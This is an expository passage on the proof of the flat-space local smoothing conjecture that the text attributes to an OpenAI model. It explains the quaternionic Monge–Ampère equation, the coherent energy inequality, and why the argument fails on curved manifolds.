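The comparison principle also shows that there is at most one solution. If there were two, applying the principle in both directions would show that each is less than or equal to the other, so they would be equal.

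### Why a solution exists

The proof solves the equation with a theorem about regions that are periodic in x. The theorem requires a smooth function r that is negative inside the region, vanishes with nonzero gradient on the wall, and has a positive definite quaternionic Hessian. On the fibers, r = 100|W|² + 100|Φ/a|² − 1 has these properties. The theorem also requires that the background's Hessian H(B₀) have no negative eigenvalues and that the right side of the equation be larger than det H(B₀). Since H(B₀) has rank one and n is at least 2, this determinant is zero, so λμ only has to be positive.

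Under these conditions there is exactly one smooth solution u for which H(B₀ + u) is positive definite. There are also constants b ≥ b′ > 0 such that

br ≤ u ≤ b′r.

Because r is negative, the larger constant gives the lower function. The two functions, known as barriers, are negative and rise to zero at the wall, and u lies between them. The solution also depends smoothly on t and τ, all the way up to the wall. The proof needs this smoothness because it later differentiates integrals over the fibers with respect to t and τ.

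Semyon Alesker developed the theory of such equations. Alesker's *Quaternionic Monge-Ampère equations* proves that generalized solutions, which need not be smooth, exist and are unique in bounded regions whose boundaries satisfy a quaternionic version of convexity. In the same period Alesker obtained smooth solutions on balls. OpenAI's fiber regions are periodic in x, so the write-up includes its own existence theorem. Wang's proof of that theorem adapts a method that Luis Caffarelli, Louis Nirenberg and Joel Spruck published in 1984 for the real Monge–Ampère equation.

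The method starts from an equation whose solution is known and changes it gradually. The function u = r solves the equation when the right side is det H(B₀ + r). For θ between 0 and 1, consider the right side

g_θ = (1 − θ) det H(B₀ + r) + θλμ.

A solution exists at θ = 0. If one exists for some θ, one also exists for all nearby values, because a small change in the right side leads to a linear elliptic equation that always has a solution. But the solutions might become singular before θ reaches 1. The determinant fixes only the product of the eigenvalues, and 10⁶ and 10^(−6) have the same product as 1 and 1. One therefore has to bound the second derivatives uniformly in θ. This bounds all the eigenvalues from above and, since their product is known, also keeps each of them away from zero.

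The barriers bound u everywhere and its slope at the wall. Differentiating the equation once and applying the maximum principle reduces the bound on the first derivatives to a bound at the wall. Differentiating twice and applying the principle again does the same for the second derivatives. At the wall, the second derivatives fall into three groups.

The second derivatives along the wall follow from the slope of u and the shape of the wall, because u is constant there. For the mixed derivatives, which combine a direction along the wall with the perpendicular direction, Wang adapts an argument of Caffarelli, Nirenberg and Spruck and differentiates the equation along a rigid motion that stays close to the wall near the chosen point. This motion combines a translation with a quaternionic rotation, so it preserves the form of the equation. The remaining second derivative, perpendicular to the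 wall, appears in only one diagonal entry of the Hessian in a suitable basis. The determinant is therefore linear in this derivative, and one can solve the equation for it.

Quaternionic rotations mix all four components, but a fiber has only three real variables for each coordinate. The proof therefore adds a fourth, periodic variable in the k position and extends all the data to be constant in it. Shifting a solution in this variable gives a solution of the same equation. Since the solution is unique, it doesn't depend on the added variable either, so it solves the original equation.

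Once the second derivatives are bounded, a general regularity theory due to Evans and Krylov controls how much they vary from point to point. A limit of solutions is then also a solution, and the process reaches θ = 1.

Ma and Zhu obtained a more general existence theorem by adapting Zhu's 2017 doctoral thesis, and point out that OpenAI's theorem is a special case. Their theorem requires only a subsolution instead of a function like r. A subsolution is a function with a positive definite Hessian, the correct boundary values, and a determinant at least as large as the prescribed one. Under OpenAI's assumptions, B₀ + br is a subsolution when b is large. Their theorem also covers ring-shaped regions between two spheres in the auxiliary variables, for which no suitable r exists. The proof of local smoothing does not need such regions, since its fiber regions are balls in W and Φ/a.

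The type of equation and the method for solving it were thus known before October 2026. OpenAI's model used them in a new way, with a conserved density on the right side, a rank-one background that corrects the exponent, and a separate equation on every fiber. *Two-Dimensional Local Smoothing in Noncommutative Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) has since applied the same combination in a noncommutative setting, where the time components of conserved currents are again the sources of the equations.

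### The cofactor identity

To use the potential, the proof must integrate by parts with expressions that contain determinants. It does this with the cofactor C(A) of a Hermitian matrix A, which measures how the determinant responds to a small change:

d/dt det(A + tB) at t = 0 is equal to C(A) : B.

For a 2 × 2 matrix A, taking the cofactor C(A) exchanges the two diagonal entries and changes the sign of the other two. For a positive definite matrix A of any size, C(A) = (det A)A^(−1).

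If A is the quaternionic Hessian of a smooth function ψ, its cofactor satisfies

Σ_a Ḡ_a C_ab = 0 for every b.

In real coordinates, every column of the cofactor has zero divergence. An expression such as C(H(ψ)) : H(w) is therefore the divergence of a vector field, so its integral over a region reduces to a boundary term.

With two coordinates, one can check the identity by hand. For b = 1, the entries are C₁₁ = H₂₂(ψ) and C₂₁ = −H₂₁(ψ), so the claim is that

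Ḡ₁ H₂₂(ψ) = Ḡ₂ H₂₁(ψ).

By definition H₂₁(ψ) = G₂Ḡ₁ψ, so the right side is Ḡ₂G₂Ḡ₁ψ. The product Ḡ₂G₂ is the Laplacian in the three real variables of the second coordinate, because the mixed terms cancel as before. This Laplacian has real coefficients, so it commutes with Ḡ₁. Applied to ψ, it gives H₂₂(ψ), so the right side equals Ḡ₁H₂₂(ψ). The case b = 2 is the same with the two coordinates exchanged.

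In *Solvability of the quaternionic Monge-Ampere equation on compact manifolds* (2011), Alesker wrote the operator C(H(ψ)) : H(w) as a divergence for positive definite Hessians in any number of coordinates. OpenAI's proof also needs this identity for Hessians that are singular or have negative eigenvalues, and derives it using a polynomial argument.

For m coordinates, each entry of the cofactor is a polynomial of degree m−1 in the second derivatives of ψ. One can replace the m−1 copies of ψ in each product by m−1 different functions and test the resulting identity on exponentials. The quaternionic Hessian of an exponential has rank one, so it is determined by a single quaternion vector. A sum of m−1 such matrices has rank at most m−1 and is singular, and the cofactor of a singular positive semidefinite matrix sends every vector in its image to zero. Taking the divergence multiplies the cofactor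 by the sum of the m−1 vectors, which lies in that image, so the result is zero. The identity has constant coefficients and holds for all exponentials, so it holds for all smooth functions.

The proof uses this generality in two places. First, the small matrix field that keeps the density positive is a multiple of C(H(r)), where the Hessian includes derivatives in t and τ and is singular. The time–time entry of C(H(r)) is the determinant of the Hessian of r on the fiber, which is positive. Second, the energy calculation applies the identity to the Hessians of B₀ + θu for θ between 0 and 1, which also include derivatives in t and τ and may have negative eigenvalues.

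## The energy inequality that completes the proof

Write z = (t, τ) for the time and its two auxiliary variables, with τ = τ₁ + kτ₂. The raw energy of the fiber over z is the integral of depth times density,

F₀(z) = ∫ (−u) μ dx dP dZ.

Since the depth grows like μ^(1/(n−1)), the raw energy behaves like the integral of |wave|^(p_c) at time t. To prove the annular estimate, one has to show that the energy at times 1 to 2 cannot be much larger than the energy at time 0. The current is conserved in all variables together, so it gives no formula for the time derivative of F₀ alone. It does give one for the Laplacian in all three base variables,

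Δ_z F₀ = ∂²F₀/∂t² + ∂²F₀/∂τ₁² + ∂²F₀/∂τ₂².

Unlike in the wave equation, the time term here has the same sign as the terms for the other two variables. The energy therefore satisfies the same kind of inequality as steady temperatures in a solid, and the proof uses this inequality to compare the energy at different times.

### A model with two variables

Wang works out the calculation in a small real example with one base variable z and one fiber variable x between −1 and 1. Let A be a positive semidefinite 2 × 2 matrix field with divergence-free columns and A_zz > 0. The potential solves u_xx = A_zz with u = 0 at x = ±1, and the raw energy is

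F₀(z) = ∫ (−u) A_zz dx.

Conservation means that ∂A_zz/∂z = −∂A_zx/∂x and ∂A_zx/∂z = −∂A_xx/∂x. Whenever a z-derivative falls on A, one can replace it by an x-derivative and move that onto u by integrating by parts. Doing this twice gives

F₀″ = −∫ (A_zz u_zz + 2A_zx u_zx + A_xx u_xx) dx + [A_xx u_x],

where the bracket is the value at x = 1 minus the value at x = −1. This is the flux through the ends of the fiber. The integrand is A : D²u, the pairing of A with the Hessian of u. It would be nonnegative if D²u had no negative eigenvalues, but the equation guarantees only that u_xx is positive.

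Completing the square separates the part with a known sign. For any numbers q and m,

u_zz q² + 2u_zx qm + u_xx m² = u_xx (m + (u_zx/u_xx) q)² + (det D²u / u_xx) q².

The coefficient det D²u / u_xx is called the Schur complement of u_xx. The first term on the right is never negative, so it comes from a positive semidefinite matrix Σ. Pairing both sides with A multiplies the Schur complement by A_zz, which equals u_xx, and so

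A : D²u = A : Σ + det D²u.

The pairing A : Σ is nonnegative because both matrices are positive semidefinite. The determinant u_zz u_xx − u_zx² can have either sign. To remove it, add to the energy the correction

E(z) = −½ ∫ u_x² dx.

Differentiating twice in z and integrating by parts in x gives E″ = ∫ det D²u dx. The corrected energy F = F₀ + E therefore satisfies

F″ + ∫ A : Σ dx = [A_xx u_x].

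For example, take A_zz = 2(1 + z²), A_zx = −4xz and A_xx = 2x². The columns of this field are divergence-free, and it is positive semidefinite for |z| ≤ 1/√3. The potential is u = (1 + z²)(x² − 1), and the raw energy is F₀ = (8/3)(1 + z²)². At z = 0 the flux is 8 but F₀″ is 32/3, so the flux does not bound the second derivative of the raw energy. The determinant of D²u is negative here and contributes the excess. The corrected energy is F = (4/3)(1 + z²)², with F″ = 16/3 at z = 0. Adding ∫ A : Σ dx = 8/3 gives 8, which equals the flux.

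### The energy balance

The same steps work for the current, with the quaternionic Hessian in place of D²u. Let D be the Hessian of B₀ + u on the fiber, so that det D = λμ. The full Hessian H(B₀ + u) has one more row and column, for time. Completing the square in the fiber directions leaves a positive semidefinite matrix Σ and the Schur complement det H(B₀ + u)/det D in the time–time position. Pairing with the current A multiplies this number by μ, and the auxiliary equation cancels μ again. Since A : H(B₀) = 0,

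A : H(u) = A : Σ + λ^(−1) det H(B₀ + u).

The region of integration changes from fiber to fiber, so Wang integrates the energy against a smooth function η(z) instead of differentiating it directly. The quaternionic Hessian of η has only one nonzero entry, Δ_z η in the time–time position, so A : H(η) = μ Δ_z η. Because the columns of A are divergence-free, the divergence theorem moves both derivatives from η to u. The result is

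Δ_z F₀ = (flux through the wall) − ∫ A : Σ − λ^(−1) ∫ det H(B₀ + u),

with the last two integrals over the fiber.

The correction now has to be a quantity whose Laplacian is the integral of the full determinant. The proof obtains it by scaling the potential. For each θ between 0 and 1, the cofactor of H(B₀ + θu) is another matrix field with divergence-free columns. Its time–time entry is the determinant of the fiber Hessian D_θ of B₀ + θu, and its pairing with H(u) is the θ-derivative of det H(B₀ + θu). Integrating by parts with this field, and then integrating over θ, gives

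E(z) = λ^(−1) ∫ u (∫₀¹ det D_θ dθ) dx dP dZ and Δ_z E = λ^(−1) ∫ det H(B₀ + u).

The contribution from θ = 0 vanishes because the background has rank one and its full determinant is zero. In the model, where the fiber Hessian is θu_xx, the formula for E reduces to −½ ∫ u_x² dx.

The cofactor produces no flux through the wall. The coefficient of this flux is the determinant of the Hessian of B₀ + θu restricted to the directions orthogonal to the wall's quaternionic normal. If τ changes while W and Φ stay fixed, neither the defining function r nor the background changes. The corresponding quaternionic direction is a null direction of this smaller Hessian, so the determinant is zero.

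Adding the two Laplacians cancels the full determinant exactly, which gives Wang's Lemma 3.2 for F = F₀ + E:

Δ_z F + ∫ A : Σ dx dP dZ = flux through the fiber wall.

If u changes by a small amount v on a fixed fiber, λE changes by ∫ v det D to first order, so E is a kind of antiderivative of the determinant. Wang identifies E as the quaternionic version of an energy that Mabuchi introduced in complex geometry in 1986. *Continuous solutions to the quaternionic Monge–Ampère equation on locally flat HKT manifolds* (2026) proves that a quaternionic Monge–Ampère energy on a class of curved spaces is non-decreasing and concave.

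Since E is negative, one must also check that it does not cancel most of the raw energy. Adding a rank-one matrix changes a determinant linearly, so

det D_θ = θⁿ det D + (1 − θ)θ^(n−1) C(D) : H_fib(B₀),

where C(D) is the cofactor and H_fib is the Hessian on the fiber. The first term contributes −F₀/(n+1) to E. The second also makes E more negative, but another integration by parts shows that it contributes at most the same amount. Hence

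((n−1)/(n+1)) F₀ ≤ F ≤ (n/(n+1)) F₀.

The corrected energy is between one half and three quarters of the raw energy in three dimensions, and between one third and two thirds of it in the plane.

### Why the flux through the wall is small

A cutoff that vanishes near the boundary would remove the flux, but a general cutoff would break the conservation law here. *Compensated Integrability in bounded domains ; Applications to gases* uses such cutoffs for matrix fields whose divergence may be nonzero. The proof can cut off freely only in the passive coordinate Φ, because the current has components in the directions where W, the center of the filter, changes.

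The cutoff in Φ removes the wave from part of the wall, and the Gaussian takes care of the rest. The wall is the set where |W|² + |Φ/a|² = 1/100, and the cutoff removes the wave's current where |Φ/a| ≥ 1/20. On the remaining part,

|W|² ≥ 1/100 − 1/400 = 3/400,

so |W| is at least √3/20, or about 0.087. The wave itself contains only slopes v with |v| ≤ γ, for a small fixed γ. The filters at the wall thus look for waves in directions that the data do not contain.

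At auxiliary radius s = |τ|, the square of the filter's weight is about exp(−Rs|W − v|²), up to constants in the exponent. For slopes up to 1/30, the distance |W − v| at this part of the wall is at least 0.053. The squared weight there is at most 0.06 when the product κy in the exact weight is 1,000, and at most about 5 × 10^(−13) when κy is 10,000.

Write N(t) for the integral of |e^(−it√−Δ) f(x)|^(p_c) over x. For s between 2a and 3, Wang obtains

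flux ≤ C a² s^(−2) (Rs)^m e^(−c₁Rs) N(t),

where m is a fixed power and c₁ does not depend on γ. The factor s^(−2) comes from the slope of the wall. Since W = P/Y and |Y| is comparable to s, the gradient of |W|² has size at most of order 1/s, and it enters the flux twice.

To turn this into an inequality for F alone, one needs a lower bound for the energy in terms of the same N(t).

### How the energy measures the wave

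The filters near the middle of the fiber provide the lower bound. For |W| ≤ γ, the center of the filter is close to every slope in the wave, so the weight is never smaller than about e^(−Cγ²Rs). Dividing by the weight recovers the wave from its filtered version. If the wave has height h at a point x₀, then the density is at least

c (R/s)^(n−1) (Rs)^(−m) e^(−Cγ²Rs) h²

throughout a ball of radius 1/R around the corresponding point of the fiber. The spatial averaging of the current is useful here, because it makes one large value of the wave visible at every point of the ball. By the comparison principle for the auxiliary equation, such a density forces a depth of order R^(−2) times its power 1/(n−1). Multiplying depth by density and integrating over the central part of the fiber gives

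F ≥ c a² (Rs)^(−m) e^(−Cγ²Rs) N(t).

Here m may be a larger power than before.

For the upper bound, let Π(x) be the average of |wave|² over distances of about s around x, raised to the power 1/(n−1). The density is at most s^(−2(n−1)) (Rs)^m Π^(n−1), up to a constant. To bound the depth, the proof compares the solution with

B₀ + C(Rs)^m rΠ,

where r is the function that is negative inside the fiber region and zero on its wall. For large C this function has a determinant of at least λμ, provided that Π varies slowly enough for its derivatives to be harmless. That is why the average extends over distances of about s instead of 1/R. By the comparison principle the function lies below B₀ + u, and the depth is therefore at most of order (Rs)^m Π.

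The product of depth and density is then of order Πⁿ, apart from powers of s and Rs. This is the averaged |wave|² to the power p_c/2, and averaging cannot increase its integral beyond N(t). The auxiliary part of the fiber has volume of order a² s^(2(n−1)), which cancels the negative power of s in the density. Altogether,

F ≤ C a² (Rs)^m N(t).

These bounds are most useful near |τ| = 1/R. Since a = K/R with K fixed, Rs is 2K on the circle |τ| = 2a and 4K on the circle |τ| = 4a. All powers and exponentials of Rs are then constants, and Wang's Proposition 3.3 states that

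F(t, τ) ≥ c a² N(t) for |τ| = 2a, and F(0, τ) ≤ C a² N(0) for |τ| = 4a.

At |τ| = 1 the lower bound contains e^(−Cγ²R), so it says almost nothing about the size of the wave. It still suffices for comparing the energy with the flux. Dividing the bound for the flux by the lower bound for F cancels N(t) and leaves a power of Rs times e^(−(c₁ − Cγ²)Rs). The proof chooses γ so small that Cγ² < c₁/2. The exponential then decays and absorbs the power. Discarding the nonnegative integral of A : Σ from the energy balance gives

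Δ_z F ≤ VF, with V = C|τ|^(−2) e^(−cR|τ|).

This inequality no longer contains the wave, the current or the potential. It involves one nonnegative function of three real variables.

### From time 1 back to time 0

If V were zero, the inequality would mean that F is superharmonic, so its value at the center of any ball is at least its average over the ball. A steady temperature in a solid with internal heat sources has this property. When the temperature is nowhere below zero, a hot region keeps its surroundings warm. Similarly, a large energy at times 1 to 2 forces a substantial energy at time 0. The initial data limit the energy at time 0, so they also limit the energy at times 1 to 2.

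The two times are about 1 apart, while the useful circles have radius about 1/R. Comparing the two times directly along such a narrow region would lose far too much. For example, in a strip of width w, the function sin(πx/w) e^(−πy/w) is harmonic, positive inside and zero on the edges, and it falls by a factor e^(−π/w) over a distance of 1, which is about 10^(−1364) when w = 1/1000. The proof avoids this loss by first moving out to |τ| = 1, where the region is wide enough to change the time with only a fixed loss.

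Let b = 2a, and let F̄(t, s) be the average of F over the circle |τ| = s. Averaging removes the angular part of the Laplacian, so

∂²F̄/∂t² + ∂²F̄/∂s² + (1/s) ∂F̄/∂s ≤ V(s) F̄.

The comparison in Wang's Lemma 3.4 then has three steps:

1. Moving outward, one averages F̄ over times 0 to 3 with the weight sin(πt/3), which is at least 0.86 between times 1 and 2. Two integrations by parts turn the time derivative into a constant, π²/9, that joins V. Comparison with a radial solution that vanishes at s = 3 shows that the average near s = 1 is at least a constant times its value at s = b, divided by log(3/b).
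2. Near s = 1, a chain of overlapping balls connects times 1 to 2 with all times between −1 and 1. In each ball the mean value inequality preserves a fixed fraction of the energy. Neither the size nor the number of balls depends on R.
3. Moving inward at time 0, one compares F̄ with a solution that vanishes at s = b and at times ±1. This gives a lower bound at s = 2b and costs another factor of log(1/b).

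The solution in the last step is zero at s = b, so it gives no information on that circle. The proof therefore measures the initial energy on the larger circle |τ| = 2b = 4a.

The potential V weakens each bound by only a constant factor. It is as large as R² near s = b, up to a constant, but decays within a distance of about 1/R. The lemma requires a bound for ∫ s log(s/b) V(s) ds from b to 3, and setting s = bρ gives at most

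C ∫₁^∞ (log ρ / ρ) e^(−2cKρ) dρ,

which does not depend on R.

Combining the comparison with the estimates on the two circles gives

a² ∫₁² N(t) dt ≤ C ∫₁² F̄(t, b) dt ≤ C (log R)² F̄(0, 2b) ≤ C (log R)² a² N(0),

where C may change from one step to the next. The factors a² cancel, and taking the p_c-th root gives the critical annular estimate for one cap, with its factor (log R)^(2/p_c). Adding the caps and summing over frequencies then gives the conjecture, as described earlier.

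### The origin of the two logarithms

The logarithms come from harmonic functions in the plane. If U depends only on the radius s, its Laplacian is zero when (sU′)′ = 0. Then sU′ is constant, so U = A + B log s for constants A and B. The solution that equals 1 at s = b and 0 at s = 3 is log(3/s)/log(3/b). The one that equals 0 at s = b and 1 at s = 1 is log(s/b)/log(1/b).

The outward passage resembles a thin hot wire inside a cold pipe, and the inward passage a thin cold wire inside a hot pipe. In both cases most of the temperature difference lies close to the wire. The table evaluates the two formulas, omitting V and the variation in time. The last column is the cube root of the combined loss, which is the effect on the L³ norm in three dimensions.

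| Inner radius b | Fraction left at s = 1 after moving outward | Fraction left at s = 2b after moving inward | Combined loss in energy | Loss in L³ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(−3) | 0.137 | 0.100 | 73 | 4.2 |
| 10^(−6) | 0.074 | 0.050 | 271 | 6.5 |
| 10^(−12) | 0.038 | 0.025 | 1,042 | 10.1 |

Squaring b roughly halves each fraction, so the energy loss grows nearly fourfold as R grows from a thousand to a million.

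The argument depends on time having exactly two auxiliary variables, because the inward and outward passages then each reduce the energy by only a logarithmic factor. With one variable, the radial harmonic functions would be affine in s, and the inward passage would reduce the energy by a factor of order R. With three, they would be affine in 1/s, and the outward passage would reduce it by a factor of the same order. Either loss would be too large for the conjecture.

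### Scales without an induction

The quantity |τ| acts as a measure of scale. As it increases from 1/R to 1, the filter's width shrinks from a fixed angle to the angle of a single wave packet. The inductions in the decoupling proofs of Wolff and of Bourgain and Demeter cover the same range of angles.

Those inductions multiply the constant in the estimate at every step, while in OpenAI's proof a single comparison covers the whole range. One can still divide it into doublings s = 2^j b to see why no such product appears. The effect of V at the j-th doubling depends on

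s² V(s) = C e^(−2cK·2^j),

which decreases so fast that the sum over all doublings stays bounded, even with the weight j that the lemma requires. Errors therefore do not accumulate as the number of scales increases. The two logarithms are the cost of moving between the radii, and they would be there even if V were zero.

Wang calls the whole technique the coherent energy method, because its energy comes from squaring the filtered waves after adding them. Wang suggests that the method may succeed because it keeps more information about interference than induction on scales does.

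The energy balance gives this suggestion some support. It is an identity for every wave, and the determinant cancels even for a single mode. The proof then discards only the integral of A : Σ, whose sign is known. The estimates for individual fibers are less precise and lose powers of Rs. On the two small circles these losses are constants, and elsewhere the exponential decay of the flux outweighs them.

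## Why the proof needs flat space

The analog of Sogge's conjecture can fail on a curved space. In every dimension n ≥ 3, waves at the critical exponent p_c grow by a positive power of R on some curved spaces, including some that are almost flat, even after averaging over time. A proof of the flat case must therefore use a property of flat space that those spaces lack.

### Waves on a curved space

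A Riemannian manifold is a space with a metric, a rule for measuring lengths and angles that may vary from point to point. The surface of the Earth is an example with n = 2, and it is compact, which here means that it has finite extent and no edge. On a manifold, the Laplace–Beltrami operator replaces the Laplacian in the wave equation, and its coefficients depend on position because the metric does. Wave packets travel along geodesics, the counterparts of straight lines.

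Andreas Seeger, Sogge and Stein proved that, at a single time, waves on a compact manifold lose no more derivatives than waves in flat space. The open question was for which p averaging over times from 1 to 2 gives the full saving, meaning every amount below 1/p.

Analysts usually treat this as a question about Fourier integral operators, which have the form

𝓕f(x, t) = ∫ e^(iφ(x,t;ξ)) a(x, t; ξ) f̂(ξ) dξ.

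In flat space, the phase φ is x·ξ − t|ξ|. On a manifold, a more complicated φ describes the half-wave in local coordinates. At each point (x, t), the derivatives of φ in x and t trace out a cone as ξ varies. The standard assumption is that this cone curves in all n−1 directions perpendicular to its rays. For waves on a manifold, it curves the same way in all of these directions, as it does in flat space. The assumption also allows cones that curve upward in some directions and downward in others.

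### Geodesics that gather in a plane

Minicozzi and Sogge, in *Negative results for Nikodym maximal functions and related oscillatory integrals*, gave an explicit metric in three dimensions. It assigns to a frequency ξ at the point x the length

p(x, ξ) = √(|ξ|² + 2α(x₂)ξ₁ξ₃),

where α(s) = e^(1/s) for s < 0 and α(s) = 0 for s ≥ 0. The function α is smooth, and the space is exactly flat where x₂ ≥ 0.

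A wave packet obeys Hamilton's equations, dx/dt = ∂p/∂ξ and dξ/dt = −∂p/∂x. Consider one that passes through (x₁, 0, 0) at t = 0 with frequency direction (sin θ, cos θ, 0). Because ξ₃ = 0, the derivative of p in x₂ vanishes and ξ never changes. Integrating dx/dt gives the path

(x₁ + t sin θ, t cos θ, tan θ · A(t cos θ)), where A(s) is the integral of α from 0 to s.

For t ≥ 0, A is zero and the packet stays in the plane x₃ = 0. For t < 0, it is outside that plane, at a distance that depends on θ. As x₁, θ and t vary, these paths fill an open region of space on the side x₂ < 0. Every point of that region therefore lies on a geodesic that later runs inside the plane x₃ = 0. Straight lines cannot do this, because a line with a segment in a plane lies entirely in that plane.

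Suppose wave trains fill the region in about R disjoint tubes of width R^(−1/2), with a total volume of about 1. Once they cross into the flat part, they all lie within about R^(−1/2) of the plane, in a slab of volume about R^(−1/2). The volume they occupy shrinks by a factor of K = R^(1/2), which is about 32 when R = 1000. In Yung's example with straight tubes, K was only about log R, or about 7 for the same R.

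With random signs, the height of the wave increases by about √K, so its L^p norm increases by

K^(1/2−1/p) = R^((1/2)(1/2−1/p)).

The trains stay in the slab for a fixed length of time, so averaging over time does not reduce this growth. The full saving would allow growth of at most R^(1−3/p). The two powers are equal at p = 10/3, and for smaller p the wave grows by more than this bound. At p = 3 it grows by a factor of R^(1/12), whereas OpenAI's theorem for flat space allows growth of at most a power of log R.

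Minicozzi and Sogge did this kind of count for oscillatory integrals whose phase is the distance between two points. *Variable coefficient Wolff-type inequalities and sharp local smoothing estimates for wave equations* (Beltran, Hickman and Sogge, 2018) explains how such counterexamples carry over to local smoothing.

In higher odd dimensions, geodesics that fill an open region can gather in a plane of dimension (n+1)/2. The same calculation, with K = R^((n−1)/4), rules out the full saving for p < 2 + 8/(3n−3). When n is even, (n+1)/2 is not a whole number, and the best available plane has dimension (n+2)/2, so the compression is weaker and the threshold is 2 + 8/(3n−2). On a surface, where n = 2, this plane has dimension 2, so there is no compression, and the threshold is 4, the same as p_c. Minicozzi and Sogge also proved that geodesics of this kind cannot gather in a set of dimension below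 (n+1)/2 on any manifold, so their odd-dimensional examples are as compressed as possible.

Assuming that the metric is nearly flat or given by convergent power series does not help either. If α(s) = s^k, the paths stay within a distance δ of the plane for a time of about δ^(1/(k+1)), which increases with k. For any exponent between p_c and the threshold, Minicozzi and Sogge could choose such a metric, arbitrarily close to the flat one, for which their oscillatory integral estimate fails. The case k = 1 gives no counterexample. In that case, the curvature that governs motion toward the plane stays away from zero near x₂ = 0, while for k ≥ 2 it vanishes at x₂ = 0. Minicozzi and Sogge suggested that a lower bound on the size of the curvature might improve the estimates, but doubted that this condition alone would be enough.

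### What holds on every manifold

Decoupling carries over to curved spaces. Beltran and colleagues showed that in balls of radius slightly below R^(−1/2), a general operator is close to one from flat space, where the theorem of Bourgain and Demeter applies. Induction on scales then gives the full saving for p ≥ 2(n+1)/(n−1), as in flat space. Local smoothing at p_c can't carry over in the same way, because it fails for the metrics of Minicozzi and Sogge, which also look flat in such small balls.

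For the wider class of operators, the decoupling range is already the best possible in odd dimensions. In three dimensions, Beltran and colleagues adapted an example of Bourgain's, an integral over y₁ and y₂ with the phase

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + ½(y₁ + x₃y₂)².

On the surface x₂ = x₁x₃, this equals x₁(y₁ + x₃y₂) + ½(y₁ + x₃y₂)², so it is constant along every line y₁ + x₃y₂ = constant. At every point of the surface, the contributions from a whole line therefore add up without cancelling. This concentration rules out the full saving for p < 4. The cone in this example curves upward in one direction and downward in another, so it does not come from a wave equation on a manifold.

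Gan and Wu (2025) improved on the decoupling results for manifolds in *On local smoothing estimates for wave equations*. They proved the full saving for p ≥ 10/3 in three dimensions, which is sharp, and for p ≥ 2 + 8/(3n−4) in higher dimensions. With He and Li, they then proved it for p > 2 + 8/(3n−3) in every odd dimension. Wang (2026), in *Wave Packet Density in Local Smoothing*, improved the even-dimensional range to p > 2 + 8/(3n−2−4/(n+1)), still slightly short of the conjectured threshold.

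Gao, Liu, Miao and Xi solved the problem for surfaces in *Square function estimates and Local smoothing for Fourier Integral Operators* (2020). They adapted the square function method of Guth, Wang and Zhang and obtained the same range as in the plane.

The table gives the values of p at which each range begins, rounded to two decimals and ignoring whether the endpoint is included.

| Dimension n | Flat space (p_c) | Fails on some manifolds below | Proved on all compact manifolds above | Fails for some Fourier integral operators below |
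|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 2.80 | 2.87 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.40 | 2.50 | 2.52 | 2.67 |

Gan and Wu based their proof on a quantity they call wave packet density. For each angle s between R^(−1/2) and 1, they group packets whose directions lie in the same sector of angle s and that start in the same box, which has one side of length s² and n−1 sides of length s. The density is the square root of the largest energy per unit volume in any of these groups. It replaces the maximum height of the wave in the estimates. It is also compatible with the rescaling of the cone, which makes an induction on scales possible.

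The proof then bounds μ, the number of packets that can meet at a typical point where the wave is large. Light rays that cross a given ray are essentially disjoint away from it, so the packets that cross one packet together take up a lot of space. This limits μ. A refined form of decoupling gives a better bound when μ is small, and Gan and Wu combined this form of decoupling with an L² estimate.

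Wang strengthened the L² estimate by using thin slabs, cut from packets in other directions, to cover the points where many packets meet. The energy that crosses each slab is easy to bound. This argument also gives a simpler proof of the result in odd dimensions. Wang credits ChatGPT with turning an earlier version of the estimate into the final one.

The method does not distinguish flat space from curved space well enough to reach p_c. In flat three-dimensional space, Wang considers packets that start near a sphere of radius c and move tangentially to it in all directions. At time t they all lie near a sphere of radius √(c² + t²), by Pythagoras' theorem. The packets are crowded at every time, including time 0, so the wave need not grow and the example does not contradict local smoothing. But the density is low, because packets that start in the same place have very different directions and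 fall into different groups. An estimate based on the density therefore fails below 10/3, the same threshold as on manifolds. A finer version of the density, with boxes of more varied shapes, weakens this obstruction but does not remove it.

### Where OpenAI's proof uses flatness

In the guide to OpenAI's proof, Wang writes that the proof uses flat space mainly for the conservation law for the current. That law requires the wave to extend to complex space and time, which is possible because plane waves are exact exponentials. The wave must also solve the same first-order system after an imaginary shift, and it does because the system has constant coefficients.

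Neither the extension nor the shift works in this form when the coefficients vary. Take the metric above with α(x₂) = x₂², and shift x₂ by −iq for a real number q. The coefficient becomes

(x₂ − iq)² = x₂² − q² − 2iqx₂.

A shifted solution now satisfies a different equation with complex coefficients, and the columns of the current may no longer be divergence-free. With α(s) = e^(1/s) for s < 0 and zero otherwise, the shifted equation is undefined near x₂ = 0, because no analytic function is zero on one side of a point and positive on the other.

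The shift also becomes too large for the coefficients to be treated as approximately constant. At auxiliary radius 1/R, it is about one wavelength, and a smooth coefficient hardly changes over that distance. But the comparison of energies passes through radius 1, where the shift is as large as the region itself and the change in the coefficients does not shrink as R increases.

The filter also needs flat space, because its exact Gaussian shape relies on the algebraic form of the flat cone. With variable coefficients, the corresponding filter would depend on position as well as frequency, and dividing by it to recover the wave would leave an error.

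A version of the coherent energy method for all manifolds would have to give a weaker result, because the full saving fails on some manifolds between p_c and the thresholds in the table. The method might still reach p_c on special manifolds, possibly including hyperbolic space, which has constant negative curvature. Minicozzi and Sogge expected Wolff's bounds for averages over straight tubes to extend easily to hyperbolic space, but they also expected that suitable local changes to its metric would allow their counterexamples in odd dimensions.

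*Inequalities for radial solutions to the wave equation on the hyperbolic space* (October 2026) proves local smoothing estimates in hyperbolic space for waves that depend only on the distance from one point. It estimates the formula for the wave directly instead of using OpenAI's energy argument. The symmetry of these waves also excludes arrangements in which tubes gather in a plane.

### Extensions since October 2026

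The follow-up work that uses OpenAI's method has kept the flat wave equation and changed other parts of the problem. In *Two-Dimensional Local Smoothing in Noncommutative Spaces and Its Applications*, the values of the wave are matrices or more general operators, so the order of multiplication matters. The determinants in the energy calculation can then add up to a negative number, even for a wave with two frequencies and 2 × 2 matrix coefficients. The proof cancels the unwanted terms by pairing the energy with that of the same wave under reversed multiplication. Ma and Zhu's existence theorem extends the auxiliary equation to more general spaces, but these are also flat.

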